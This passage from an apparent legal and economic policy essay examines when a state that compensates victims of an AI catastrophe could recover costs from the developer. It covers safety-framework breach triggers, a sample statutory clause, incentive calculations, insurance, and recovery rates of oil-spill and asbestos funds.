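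A breach might also count as negligence in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, a court can treat the traffic violation as carelessness without asking what a prudent driver would have done. The law that was broken must be meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm they suffered. Breaking a company's own policy would not normally qualify, because the policy is not a law. But in California, a developer that departs from its framework also breaks a statutory duty to comply with it.

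That argument would be new, and a court could easily reject it. The legislature created the duty, but the developer wrote its content, and only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Even if a court accepted it, California law generally lets a defendant rebut the presumption of negligence by showing that it acted as a prudent person trying to obey the law would have.

The legislature can avoid these disputes by making a breach a separate ground for recovery. The state then has to prove the promise, the breach and the link to the disaster, and the developer's good reasons for the breach are no defense. In *Kernan v. American Dredging Co.* (1958), the US Supreme Court applied a similar rule to a seaman's death. According to FindLaw's summary, a kerosene lamp on a scow, no more than three feet above a river, ignited vapors from petroleum on the water. Coast Guard rules required the lamp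 to be at eight feet, where it would not have ignited the vapors.

The Coast Guard's rule concerned navigation, and there had been no collision, so ordinary negligence per se would not have applied well to a fire. The Court still held the employer liable, without a showing of negligence. It relied on statutes that give seamen and railroad workers special protection, so the case is more useful to someone drafting an AI law than to someone suing under existing law.

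Illinois legislators have also considered protecting developers that follow their own safety protocols. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would free a developer from liability for a disaster it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. A breach after release would not remove the protection. The bill would probably defeat a subrogated claim by the state, since the victims would have no claim to pass on.

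Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed Illinois SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) showed no progress between February 18 and April, and there is no sign that the bill became law. But a company that supports immunity for developers that follow their protocols will find it hard to argue that courts cannot tell whether a developer followed its protocols.

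### How the Oil Pollution Act lifts its liability limit

The closest precedent for a separate trigger is the US law on oil spills. The company responsible for a spill is liable even if it was not at fault, but normally only up to a limit. OpenJurist's *33 USC 2704* gives the limit as $350 million for an onshore facility, and $75 million plus the whole cost of removing the oil for most offshore facilities. The government must adjust these amounts for inflation, so the current limits are probably higher.

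The limit does not apply if the spill was proximately caused by gross negligence, willful misconduct or "the violation of an applicable Federal safety, construction, or operating regulation". PolicyRisk's *Title 33 Navigation and Navigable Waters*, a 2026 copy of the code, has the same wording. Violations by the company's employees, agents and most contractors count as well as its own.

For example, a contractor on an offshore platform might skip a federally required pressure check because other instruments seem to make it unnecessary. If the check would have prevented a spill that does $1 billion of damage, the operator owes the full $1 billion instead of $75 million, even if skipping the check was a reasonable mistake. The operator also loses the $75 million limit if it fails to report a spill it knows about or refuses to help with the cleanup.

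The oil rule depends on public regulations that apply to every operator and that no operator can change, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. State AI laws narrow this difference by making compliance with the framework a legal duty, but the developer still decides most of its content. A federal AI statute that copied the oil act's wording would not cover breaches of a framework required only by state law, because the oil act refers to federal regulations.

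An AI law could more easily copy the idea of lifting a limit. It could make the developer repay the first $5 billion of compensation, for example, regardless of fault, and remove that limit if a breach of the developer's safety framework caused the disaster.

### The case for the trigger

The argument for a framework trigger has three parts, each with weaknesses. Supporters could argue that a developer's commitments are specific, so a court can compare them with what happened; that the developer wrote them before the disaster, so hindsight does not distort the standard; and that the developer knew more about its models than anyone else, so it can hardly call its own standard unreasonable.

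Some commitments are specific enough to enforce. A promise to run a named test before release, or to have two people approve any copying of model weights, is easy to check against the company's records. Other commitments leave almost everything to judgment. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a framework under which the company judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the "fundamental design principle" of Anthropic's version 3.0.

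A right of recovery would give developers a reason to write even vaguer promises. A possible $20 billion claim would justify redrafting that a $1 million penalty may not. Developers might also keep their firmest promises out of the document whose breach allows recovery. OpenAI (2026) already has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how it meets the California and EU requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements. A separate compliance document has ordinary uses, and this one covers substantial matters such as loss of control and incident response. But if only a breach of that document could trigger recovery, breaking a stricter promise made elsewhere would not affect what the company owed.

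The developer writes its framework before a disaster, but it can also change it before then. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz says the change broke promises that many people had relied on. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. That is a reasonable view of a voluntary policy, but it suggests that a developer may drop the promises that are hardest to keep just when a state would want to enforce them.

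Developers often amend their frameworks, sometimes for the better. Anthropic revised its policy twice in April 2026, and one revision let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request outside review of the risk reports. But the state laws give a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could weaken a commitment, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. A framework can also contain its own exceptions. AI News reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

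The developer probably knows more about its models than any regulator, but it also has a commercial interest in setting a low standard. Making breach the trigger for recovery would also be hardest on the company that promised most. A developer with forty precise commitments could breach any of them, while a rival that promised only "appropriate measures" would be much harder to find in breach. Even a well-informed developer will sometimes promise the wrong thing. If researchers discover that a promised test gives misleading results, replacing it may be the safest course and still count as a breach.

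Many breaches will also be trivial. In a company with thousands of employees, someone will eventually publish a report late or forget to sign a form. A state that had paid out $100 billion would search for any such lapse and probably find one. If any breach were enough, the rule could come close to allowing recovery without fault, and the result could depend on the developer's paperwork.

### Five conditions for a workable trigger

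A legislature can deal with most of these problems, but it has to take some control of the framework away from the developer.

**Minimum contents.** A company can cover the ten topics in the state laws with generalities. A recourse statute could require the framework to specify a named test for each listed danger, a measurable threshold, the safeguards that apply at that threshold, and the job title of anyone who may approve an exception. The safeguards should become compulsory when the model's score reaches the threshold. Otherwise a developer could avoid a breach by declining to conclude that its model was dangerous. If only breaches of these required commitments could trigger recovery, a company would not increase its legal exposure much by promising more, though a court could still treat a breach of the extra promises as evidence of negligence.

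The developer should file its framework before it releases a model or starts using it extensively inside the company. That version should apply to the model until the developer withdraws that model, even if a later edition relaxes the rules for new models. The filed copy must be complete, because state laws let developers redact what they publish. California requires developers to keep the redacted material for five years, which may be too short. Illinois has a better rule for audit reports, which developers must keep for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

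A frozen commitment can become outdated, so the developer also needs a quick way to change it. A regulator could approve changes in advance and decide urgent requests within a day. This puts some responsibility on the regulator, which could decide badly or slowly.

Under the Illinois act, auditors are to describe "material deviations" from its requirements and the reasons for them, but the act does not define the term. A recourse statute should define it, because billions of dollars could depend on the definition. Materiality should depend on the protection that the developer removed. If it depended on whether the decision was sensible, the state would again have to prove negligence.

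The oil act requires the violation to have proximately caused the spill, and the Supreme Court of India requires a similar link before a motor insurer can rely on a breach to avoid liability. An AI statute could require the developer to disprove the link, since the developer holds most of the evidence. Similarly, under section 11 of Britain's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally cannot refuse to pay because of a broken policy term if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened. For example, a shop that failed to install a required burglar alarm can still claim for a flood.

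After a disaster, an independent panel should decide whether the developer materially breached its safety framework. The Illinois audits are a partial model. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and a yearly audit could miss a breach that lasted a week. The treasury would gain from a finding against the developer, so it should not appoint the panel. The panel should also be separate from the accident investigators, so that employees can speak more freely to the investigators.

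### A sample clause

The following clause is an invented example that combines these conditions:

> 1. If the state has compensated victims of a covered disaster, it may recover from the developer what it paid for harm caused by a material breach of the registered framework. The state does not have to prove negligence.
> 2. The registered framework is the complete version that the developer filed with the regulator before releasing the model or beginning extensive internal use of it. If the developer filed no framework, or omitted a required commitment, the regulator's standard commitments apply in place of what is missing.
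> 3. A later change that weakens a commitment does not apply to the model unless the regulator approved the change beforehand. The regulator must decide urgent requests within 24 hours.
> 4. A breach is material if it removed or substantially weakened a required protection against a covered disaster.
> 5. If the broken commitment was meant to prevent the kind of event that occurred, the court shall presume that the breach caused the harm. The developer may rebut this presumption by proving that the harm would probably have occurred anyway.
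> 6. The state may sue only after an independent panel has found a material breach. Neither the treasury nor the developer may appoint the panel. The court shall consider the finding but may reject it.
> 7. Compliance with the registered framework is not a defense to a claim based on fault.

Paragraph 7 prevents the framework from shielding the developer from liability, as SB 3444 would. A developer that kept every promise in its framework could still have been grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a danger that nobody had foreseen when the framework was filed.

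### Applying the clause to a theft of model weights

A developer's registered framework requires two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights. One night its engineers discover a serious flaw in the servers that hold the weights and must move the model immediately. One of the two approvers is ill and nobody else has the authority, so the other approves the move alone. The company amends its framework the same night to allow a single approval in emergencies, and publishes the change three weeks later.

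Thieves have bribed the employee who approved the move, and he sends them a copy of the weights. They use the model to attack hospitals, and the state pays the victims $20 billion.

A negligence claim could fail because the company was fixing a dangerous flaw, and waiting for the second approver might have exposed the weights to other thieves. The state could argue that a careful company would have had a substitute available, but gross negligence would be very hard to prove. In California, the penalty for breaking the framework would be at most $1 million per violation.

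The sample clause gives the state a much better case. The emergency amendment does not apply because the regulator never approved it. The breach is material because it removed the second approval. The second approval was meant to stop one dishonest employee from stealing the model, so the court presumes that its absence caused the harm.

The developer could try to prove that the second approver would have allowed the copy anyway, for instance by showing that he had routinely approved requests without reading them. That could defeat the claim under paragraph 5, but it would also give the state evidence for a negligence claim, which paragraph 7 leaves open.

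Small changes to the facts would change the result.

| Changed fact | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| The developer kept the two-person rule but published a risk report nine days late | No recovery, because the breach is not material |
| The thieves took the weights weeks earlier through an unrelated flaw | No recovery, because the missing approval made no difference |
| The regulator approved the emergency change before the move | No breach |
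| The framework omitted a required rule on copying weights | Recovery is possible if the regulator's standard rule required two approvals |

In the original case, the developer could owe $20 billion for a decision that many careful companies might have made. It could have avoided the breach by naming a substitute approver in its framework, or by asking the regulator for an urgent exception if the flaw left enough time. If a legislature still thought this too harsh, it could cap recovery on this ground at $10 billion and require proof of gross negligence for the rest. Without that proof, the state would recover at most half of what it had paid.

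## Whether the threat of recovery makes developers more careful

A right of recovery that only moved money from developers to taxpayers after a disaster would be useful. It would be far more valuable if it helped to prevent the disaster. The argument that it would do so has five premises:

1. A public backstop removes the developer's financial stake in avoiding a catastrophe.
2. Recourse restores that stake, because a developer at fault has to repay the state.
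3. The developer can foresee when recourse will apply.
4. The developer will have assets left after the disaster.
5. The state will bring the claim.

The fifth premise depends on how governments behave. Simple arithmetic is enough to test much of the rest.

### What a precaution is worth to the developer

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The developer has assets of $50 billion and a retention of $1 billion, and a public backstop covers the rest. A precaution, such as a second independent safety test before each release, would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. (These probabilities are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.)

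The precaution is worth $500 million a year to society, because it removes a 0.5 percent annual chance of losing $100 billion. With a backstop and no recourse, the precaution saves the developer only 0.5 percent of its $1 billion retention, or $5 million a year. If the precaution costs $100 million a year, society should want it, but the developer has no financial reason to pay for it.

Now suppose the state can recover what it paid if the developer omitted the precaution and the state proves fault. The precaution then saves the developer, each year:

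**(p₀ − p₁) × R + p₀ × s × q × (A − R)**

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of catastrophe without the precaution and p₁ the chance with it. R is the retention, A is the developer's assets, s is the chance that the state sues, and q is the chance that it proves its case if it sues. The part before the plus sign is the saving on the retention, and the part after it is the recourse claim, which a developer that took the precaution avoids entirely. The formula assumes that the state's claim is larger than the developer's remaining assets, that the developer cares only about its average loss, and that courts never blame a developer that took the precaution.

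If the state always sues and proves fault 30 percent of the time, the recourse part is 1 percent × 30 percent × $49 billion, or $147 million, and adding the $5 million gives $152 million. If a gross negligence trigger cuts the chance of proof to 5 percent, the total falls to $29.5 million.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving if the state always sues | Yearly saving if it sues half the time |
|---|---|---|
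| Backstop, no recourse | $5 million | $5 million |
| Recourse for gross negligence, proved 5% of the time | $29.5 million | $17.25 million |
| Recourse for negligence, proved 30% of the time | $152 million | $78.5 million |
| Recourse without fault | $250 million | $127.5 million |

A developer facing a negligence trigger would therefore spend $100 million on the precaution if it was sure the state would sue, but not if it thought the chance of a suit was 50%.

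The formula keeps the chance of a lawsuit separate from the developer's ability to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan make the same distinction in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, between wrongdoers who never come to court and those who cannot pay. A developer has little to fear if nobody sues it, or if it is sued but has no money to pay. Legally requiring it to set money aside would make it more careful only in the second case.

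Recourse might also produce lawsuits that victims would not have brought. Polinsky and Shavell (2017), in *Subrogation and the Theory of Insurance*, find that insurers with subrogation rights bring some suits that their policyholders would not. Few victims would hire a lawyer to recover $500, but a state that had acquired 100,000 such claims could afford to pursue them together.

### How much of its stake the developer loses

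Even without a backstop, the developer would have too little incentive to avoid the catastrophe, because it is judgment-proof and could pay only half of the loss. A strictly liable AI developer with $50 billion would save $250 million a year by taking the precaution, half of what the precaution is worth to society. The backstop removes $245 million of that incentive, and recourse without fault would restore it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a judgment-proof company also has too little reason to ask whether it should take on a dangerous project at all. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm.

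Several writers on nuclear power similarly criticize liability limits. *Capping Environmental Liability*, by Heyes and Liston-Heyes, treats the American and Canadian caps as a subsidy to the industry. *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (Heyes, 2002) argues that private investors can generally choose the right projects if they bear the full consequences. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) adds that the Price-Anderson Act pools every operator's risk under the cap, so an operator has no financial reason to consider hazards specific to its own plant.

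These are arguments about incentives, and the safety record of American nuclear plants does not clearly support them. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that critical safety incidents at the plants have fallen more than tenfold, and credits insurers with much of the decline. Strict regulation and the cost of losing a plant must also have helped. A limit on liability does not necessarily make an industry careless if the industry has other strong reasons to be careful.

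An AI developer also has more to lose than its retention. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, criticizes the standard model for counting only a company's current assets and ignoring its future profits. Suppose a catastrophe would drive away customers and investors and destroy $40 billion of the developer's $50 billion value, whatever the state did. The precaution would then save its owners another $200 million a year. Under the negligence trigger, the state could recover only the remaining $10 billion, less the retention, so the trigger would add just $27 million. The first premise is therefore exaggerated for a company with a valuable business, but closer to the truth for one already near bankruptcy, whose owners have little left to lose.

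Trout concludes that other pressures on AI developers, especially the race for market share, matter at least as much as limited assets. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. That is only an intuition, but competition can easily outweigh the sums in the table. If the second safety test delayed a release by a month, the developer might lose $1 billion of sales to a rival. Society would lose much less, because customers would still get a similar product, but the developer would not accept the delay because of a threat worth $152 million a year.

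### What a fault rule restores

A fault trigger can make a developer careful even if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause, provided the state can prove its case. Shavell compares two liability rules for a company that can spend an amount x on care, which reduces the probability of harm, p(x). If the harm is h, the proper level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, a company whose assets y are less than h minimizes x + p(x)y, so it spends too little. Under a negligence rule, the company can avoid liability by taking proper care. It will therefore take proper care once its assets exceed a certain level, which is less than h.

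The same thing happens in the worked example. If the state always sued and always proved fault, the precaution would save the developer $495 million a year. That is almost the precaution's full value to society, even though the developer could pay for only half of the disaster. If the state could recover without proving fault, the precaution would save the developer only $250 million, because a developer that took it could still lose everything.

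The comparison reverses if fault is hard to prove. In the example, recourse gives the developer the same incentive to be careful with or without a fault requirement when the state can prove fault half the time. If a legislature expects the state to prove fault only 30 percent of the time, dropping the requirement would make developers more careful, but it would also bankrupt careful developers as well as careless ones.

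The state must also prove that omitting the precaution caused the catastrophe. The precaution halves the risk, so if a catastrophe happens without it, there is an even chance that the precaution would have prevented it. An ordinary civil court requires more than an even chance. If the state had only these statistics, it would lose every case, and the precaution would again save the developer only $5 million. To win, the state needs evidence about the particular disaster, such as logs showing that a second test would have exposed the flaw.

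This rule most weakens the incentive to take more modest precautions. A precaution that would prevent two catastrophes in five is worth $400 million a year to society, but no one could prove from statistics alone that omitting it probably caused a given disaster. Courts do not always apply the rule so strictly, and a statute could presume causation, as the sample clause on safety frameworks does.

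The developer may also find it cheaper to ignore a demanding standard than to meet it. *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) shows that requiring less care from a company with limited assets can make it take more. Suppose courts require safety measures that cost $300 million a year and cut the risk to 0.5 percent. If the chance of proving negligence is 30 percent, complying saves the developer only $152 million, so it does nothing. If courts instead required a $120 million package that cut the risk to 0.6 percent, complying would save it $151 million, and it would comply. Society would gain $400 million a year, compared with nothing under the stricter standard.

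This favors a gross negligence trigger, which requires less care from developers, only if the state can reliably prove that a developer fell below that standard, and gross negligence is usually hard to prove. The trigger would strongly deter obvious misconduct but do much less to discourage developers from skipping a second test. If the state could prove its case 90 percent of the time when a developer had released a model without any testing, testing would save $446 million a year on the same figures.

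Fault-based recourse also does not deter careful developers from running projects that do more harm than good. A developer that has taken the precaution still exposes other people to an expected loss of nearly $500 million a year, and expects to pay $5 million of it. If the project's only benefit is a profit of $200 million a year, society would be better off without it, but the developer would still profit by continuing. Recourse without fault would raise the developer's expected payment to $250 million a year, which is more than the project earns, so it would stop.

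### Whether the developer can foresee recourse

The threat of recourse can influence a developer only if the developer believes in the danger. If its founder thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and that the precaution would halve it, the saving he expects falls from $152 million to $15.2 million. Trout argues in both articles that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. If so, the threat of recourse would have the least effect on the developer that most needs to be more careful.

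The developer must also predict what a court will call fault. Suppose it has already taken the precaution, but courts are unpredictable and would still find it at fault after 30 percent of catastrophes. An outside certificate would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe only from 0.5 percent to 0.49 percent, which is worth $10 million to society. If the certificate also cut the chance of a finding of fault to 10 percent, it would save the developer about $50 million, so the developer would be willing to pay $40 million for it, four times its value to society.

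Liability jumps from almost nothing to the full loss once a developer's conduct counts as careless, so a developer that is unsure how much care is enough will take more than the law requires. Economists call this overdeterrence. The developer might, for example, withhold a useful model for months after safety tests had stopped finding problems.

But the same unpredictable courts would make the original precaution less attractive. If they blamed developers 30 percent of the time whether or not they took it, the precaution would save $78.5 million a year instead of $152 million. The developer would spend too much on looking careful and not enough on precautions that reduce the risk.

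A gross negligence trigger reduces this problem because ordinary mistakes don't make a developer liable. A trigger based on specific duties, such as running a named test, reduces it further, but a developer may then perform only those duties.

**Written safety analysis.** The cheapest way to avoid a finding of fault may be to avoid creating evidence. A memo warning that a model might attack power grids helps engineers fix the problem, but it also helps the state prove that managers knew about it. Suppose a developer that has omitted the precaution tells staff not to write down such doubts, and this cuts the state's chance of proving fault from 30 percent to 10 percent. The instruction costs almost nothing and saves the developer $98 million a year. The precaution, which costs $100 million, is then worth only $54 million to the developer, so the developer will no longer pay for it.

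Cyber insurance shows how withholding forensic findings can reduce safety. Trout reports that insurers' lawyers sometimes keep the findings even from the company that was attacked, which makes it more likely to suffer the same attack again.

Requiring developers to keep records would partly address the problem, and presuming fault when required records are missing would help more. If the presumption raised the state's chance of success from 30 percent to 60 percent, keeping quiet would cost a developer that had omitted the precaution another $147 million a year. But no law can list every doubt that an engineer ought to write down, which is why Trout prefers clearer and stricter liability. If the state does not have to prove fault, the developer gains much less by hiding its analysis, although it might still hide evidence about causation.

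### What the developer expects to have left

A developer may have little left after a disaster because the disaster destroyed its business, or because its owners had already taken the money out. The state can collect equally little in either case, but owners who stand to lose $40 billion of value in a catastrophe have a strong reason to prevent it. If they have instead already moved $40 billion to a parent company that the state cannot sue, the precaution saves the developer only $32 million a year, even with a negligence trigger and a state that always sues.

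Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that companies can sometimes shield assets from liability. One remedy is to let only companies with a minimum level of assets do dangerous work. He finds that the best minimum is lower than the harm a company could cause, because a higher one would exclude some companies whose work is worth the risk. If AI developers needed $100 billion in assets, only a few very large technology companies could train powerful models. Making parent companies liable would preserve more competition, if the parents were rich enough and could control what their developers did.

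The largest companies probably have enough money for the threat to matter. Trout examined whether AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could easily have paid, but many startups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, because its survival would have depended on whether investors provided more money.

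OpenAI was then valued at $300 billion, so it could perhaps have raised the money to pay a $20 billion claim. But it had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024, and its own projections implied larger losses to come. A valuation also depends on investors' expectations, which a $100 billion disaster could change overnight.

If the developer cannot pay everyone, the law also has to decide who gets paid first. Suppose the state has paid $80 billion of a $100 billion loss, victims have borne the other $20 billion, and the developer has $50 billion left to pay both. If the victims rank first, they receive $20 billion and the state receives $30 billion, but if the state ranks first, it receives all $50 billion. The developer loses $50 billion either way, so the ranking has no direct effect on how careful it is. The ranking could have an indirect effect if a state that ranked second expected to collect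 too little to justify suing.

Courts and commentators commonly hold that policyholders should recover their whole loss before their insurer recovers anything. Sykes (2001), in *Subrogation and Insolvency*, argues that it is often better for the insurer to recover first when the wrongdoer cannot pay in full. His argument is about the best terms for an insurance contract, and policyholders could presumably agree to be paid second in return for a lower premium. The victims of an AI disaster would have made no such agreement, so his argument is a weak reason to pay the state before them.

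### Private insurance against recourse

If a developer could insure itself against the state's claim, the insurer would bear some of the loss that was supposed to make the developer careful. How much this matters depends on the size of the disaster. After a $100 billion catastrophe, the developer in the example owes the state $99 billion and has $49 billion. If it has a $20 billion policy, it still owes $79 billion after the insurer pays, and so loses everything. The policy leaves the threat almost unchanged but raises what the state collects from $49 billion to $69 billion.

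Shavell gives the example of a person who has $200,000 and faces a $1 million claim. Insurance of $500,000 would still leave him bankrupt, so it does not make him careless in the usual way, by protecting his assets. But if the premium is $30,000, he has $170,000 to lose instead of $200,000, which slightly reduces his incentive to be careful.

Insurance weakens the threat of recovery more for smaller disasters. After a $15 billion disaster the state's claim would be $14 billion, and a $20 billion policy would pay all of it. Whether the developer stayed careful would then depend on the insurer. Shavell shows that if an insurer can observe how careful a company is and sets the premium accordingly, the company will take proper care. If the insurer cannot observe this, a fully insured company will take less care than it would with partial insurance or none. An insurer can easily check whether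 a developer has hired an outside testing firm, but not whether managers take the firm's warnings seriously.

Developers may not want much of this insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have borne, because he could not have paid them. A company might still buy cover if it was unsure how courts would judge its conduct. Large companies can also insure themselves through subsidiaries called captives, as Trout says Google and Microsoft already do. A captive's money belongs to the company's owners, so using one does not weaken the threat of recovery, but it also does not bring in an independent insurer to check on the company.

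The law already prevents some insurance against willful misconduct. Shavell notes that American insurance contracts may be void if they cover conduct contrary to public policy, and he adds in a later article that companies cannot insure against criminal fines and certain civil penalties. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for losses caused by the policyholder's willful act but lets them cover negligence. California courts appear to read "willful" narrowly, so some reckless decisions may be insurable there. The rules in other states need checking. English courts also generally refuse to enforce cover for losses the policyholder caused deliberately.

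Many insurers would not pay even where the law allows them to. Trout lists gross negligence and recklessness among the grounds on which insurers may refuse a claim. If the state could recover only for gross negligence and the developer's policy excluded it, the insurer would never pay the state anything. The developer would still face the threat of recovery, but the state could collect only what the developer itself had.

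An AI statute should therefore specify which kinds of recourse a developer may insure against. Banning cover for willful misconduct makes sense, because deterrence matters most there and insurers are reluctant to sell it anyway. Cover for negligence is more useful, especially if insurers inspect developers and charge careless ones more. The statute should also stop developers from passing the premiums on to the government, as vaccine manufacturers did in 1976.

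### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout's earlier proposal for a compulsory indemnity relies on a fee paid beforehand. At its best, a fee is much more effective than recourse. If the fee exactly matched what the state expected to pay on behalf of the developer in the example, it would be $990 million a year without the precaution and $495 million with it. Between the lower fee and the saving on the retention, the precaution would save the developer the full $500 million it is worth to society. The state would not have to prove anything in court, and the developer would need only enough money to pay the fee.

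Shavell gives a smaller example of the same effect. A person with $100,000 and no insurance gains $100 from cutting the chance of a large accident by 0.1 percentage points. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover and the premium reflects his care, the same reduction saves him $500.

A fee also charges careful developers for the risk that remains, which discourages projects that are not worth that risk. It replaces an optimistic founder's estimate of the danger with someone else's. Trout argues that even a crude premium, based on little more than a company's size and how widely it deploys its systems, makes risky activity more expensive.

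But a fee that depends only on computing power does not reward precautions. The developer pays the same fee whether or not it runs the second safety test, and saves $5 million by skipping it. To give as much incentive as a negligence trigger with a 30 percent chance of proof, the fee would have to reflect about 30 percent of the precaution's true effect on the risk. That may be achievable for a standard security measure, but it is much less likely for the quality of a laboratory's internal discussions.

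Governments have a poor record of setting such fees. Trout cites the pricing and financing problems of the US flood insurance program. He also notes that the federal schemes for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge essentially flat rates, and that the terrorism scheme charges them only after an attack. Private insurers may do better. According to his 2026 article, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and one successful estimate is not much evidence, but the gap between the two estimates shows how large the errors can be. If the fee in the example were too low by the same factor of 50, it would add only about $10 million to what the precaution saves.

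Recourse works best under these conditions. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe beforehand, because the court examines the developer's conduct after one has happened. Investigators may find failures that no inspector would have noticed, such as a manager who ignored a warning. A developer that behaved well pays nothing beyond its retention.

The two methods could also support each other. If a fee reflected 20 percent of the precaution's effect and the state also had the negligence trigger, the precaution would save the developer about $251 million a year. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, examine an intermediate method, the payments that American reactor owners must make after a nuclear accident. They find that larger payments give owners more reason to install safety systems quickly, and that payments based on each reactor's riskiness would produce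 more safety than equal ones. An AI industry fund that billed its members after a disaster could also base each member's payment on its riskiness.

### Developers that expect a rescue

Neither method works well if the developer expects the government to rescue it, a problem that Trout calls "charity hazard". He thinks this problem arises only when a disaster could be large enough to force the government to respond and the government considers the industry too important to lose. Frontier AI meets the first condition as long as experts cannot rule out mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. It increasingly meets the second, because administrations of both American parties have treated the industry as vital to security and the economy.

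Besides a bailout, the help could be an emergency operation to contain the damage, relief for the victims, a cheap loan or a generous government contract. A government could win its recovery suit and then give much of the money back in one of these ways, which would deter developers little more than not suing.

Trout also gives reasons to doubt that the government would rescue a developer. He looks briefly at the Deepwater Horizon spill and concludes that the companies relied on the government's emergency services and funds, but that they received little charity and the government was ultimately repaid. A catastrophe might also make voters so angry that the government punished the industry instead of rescuing it. BP, however, was an oil company with competitors that could replace it. A developer whose systems the armed forces and hospitals depended on might reasonably think that the government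 was as likely to rescue it as to sue it. A negligence trigger would then make the precaution worth $78.5 million a year to the developer, less than the $100 million it costs.

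## Whether the state would sue and how much it would collect

A developer has less reason to be careful if it doubts that the state will sue or expects it to collect little. An American oil spill fund and a French asbestos fund each recover roughly a tenth of what they pay, but partly for reasons that would not apply to a large AI developer. The nearest precedent for a single very large defendant is the Fukushima nuclear accident, after which the Japanese government kept the plant's operator in business and did not sue it.

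### Oil spills and asbestos

The figures in the table come from GAO's *U.S. Coast Guard National Pollution Funds Center* (2015) and from *PLACSS 2024*, an annex to the French social security accounts.

| Fund | Ground for recovery | Period | Paid | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Liability without fault, usually up to a limit | Fiscal years 2011–2013, without Deepwater Horizon | Over $360 million | $39 million | About 11% |
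| French asbestos fund (FIVA) | An employer's "inexcusable fault" | 2024 | €377 million | €29.1 million | 7.7% |

The American fund billed polluters $272 million in those years and collected only about 14 percent of it, though some of the rest probably came in later. The fund could not bill anyone for many of its larger payments. GAO found that in these cases the polluter had reached its liability limit, officials could not establish every element of liability, or nobody knew where the oil had come from.

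These figures understate how much polluters pay. In 2007 GAO estimated that 51 large spills since 1990 had cost between $860 million and $1.1 billion, and that the responsible companies had paid 72 to 78 percent of it. A solvent polluter usually pays for its own spill. According to GAO's *Maritime Transportation*, the fund covers costs above the liability limit and cases in which the polluter does not pay or nobody can identify it. An AI scheme that paid every victim first would also pay claims that a solvent developer could have met, so it should recover a larger share of its payments than the fund does.

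The fund does not rely on recoveries. In the years GAO examined, 60 percent of its revenue came from a tax of 8 cents on each barrel of oil. The tax lapsed in 1994 and Congress did not restore it until 2005, by which time the fund was shrinking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*, the law limits the fund's permanent appropriation for responding to spills and paying claims to $150 million a year. An AI fund with the same limit could not pay for a catastrophe unless Congress voted to let it spend more.

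The French fund fully compensates people with asbestos diseases and their families. It then takes over their claims against employers who knew or should have known of the danger and failed to protect their workers. In 2024 the fund took an average of four months and three weeks to decide a claim for compensation and about five more weeks to pay it.

FIVA wins most of its recourse actions but recovers little. FIVA's *Rapport d'activité 2015* gives a success rate of 86 percent and recoveries of €38.24 million that year, three times as much as a decade before. By 2017 the success rate was 90 percent, according to FIVA. Recoveries are probably low because many victims breathed in asbestos dust decades ago, at companies that have since closed, or cannot link their illness to an employer. Even the €29.1 million may overstate what employers paid, because French social security generally advances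 such sums and then has to pursue the employer itself.

FIVA's high success rate is weak evidence about an AI case. France's highest civil court settled the main legal question in 2002, and FIVA has relied on that ruling in its claims against many employers since. The state would probably have a single, very large claim against an AI developer, on questions no court had decided, and it would recover nothing if it lost.

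### The international oil pollution funds

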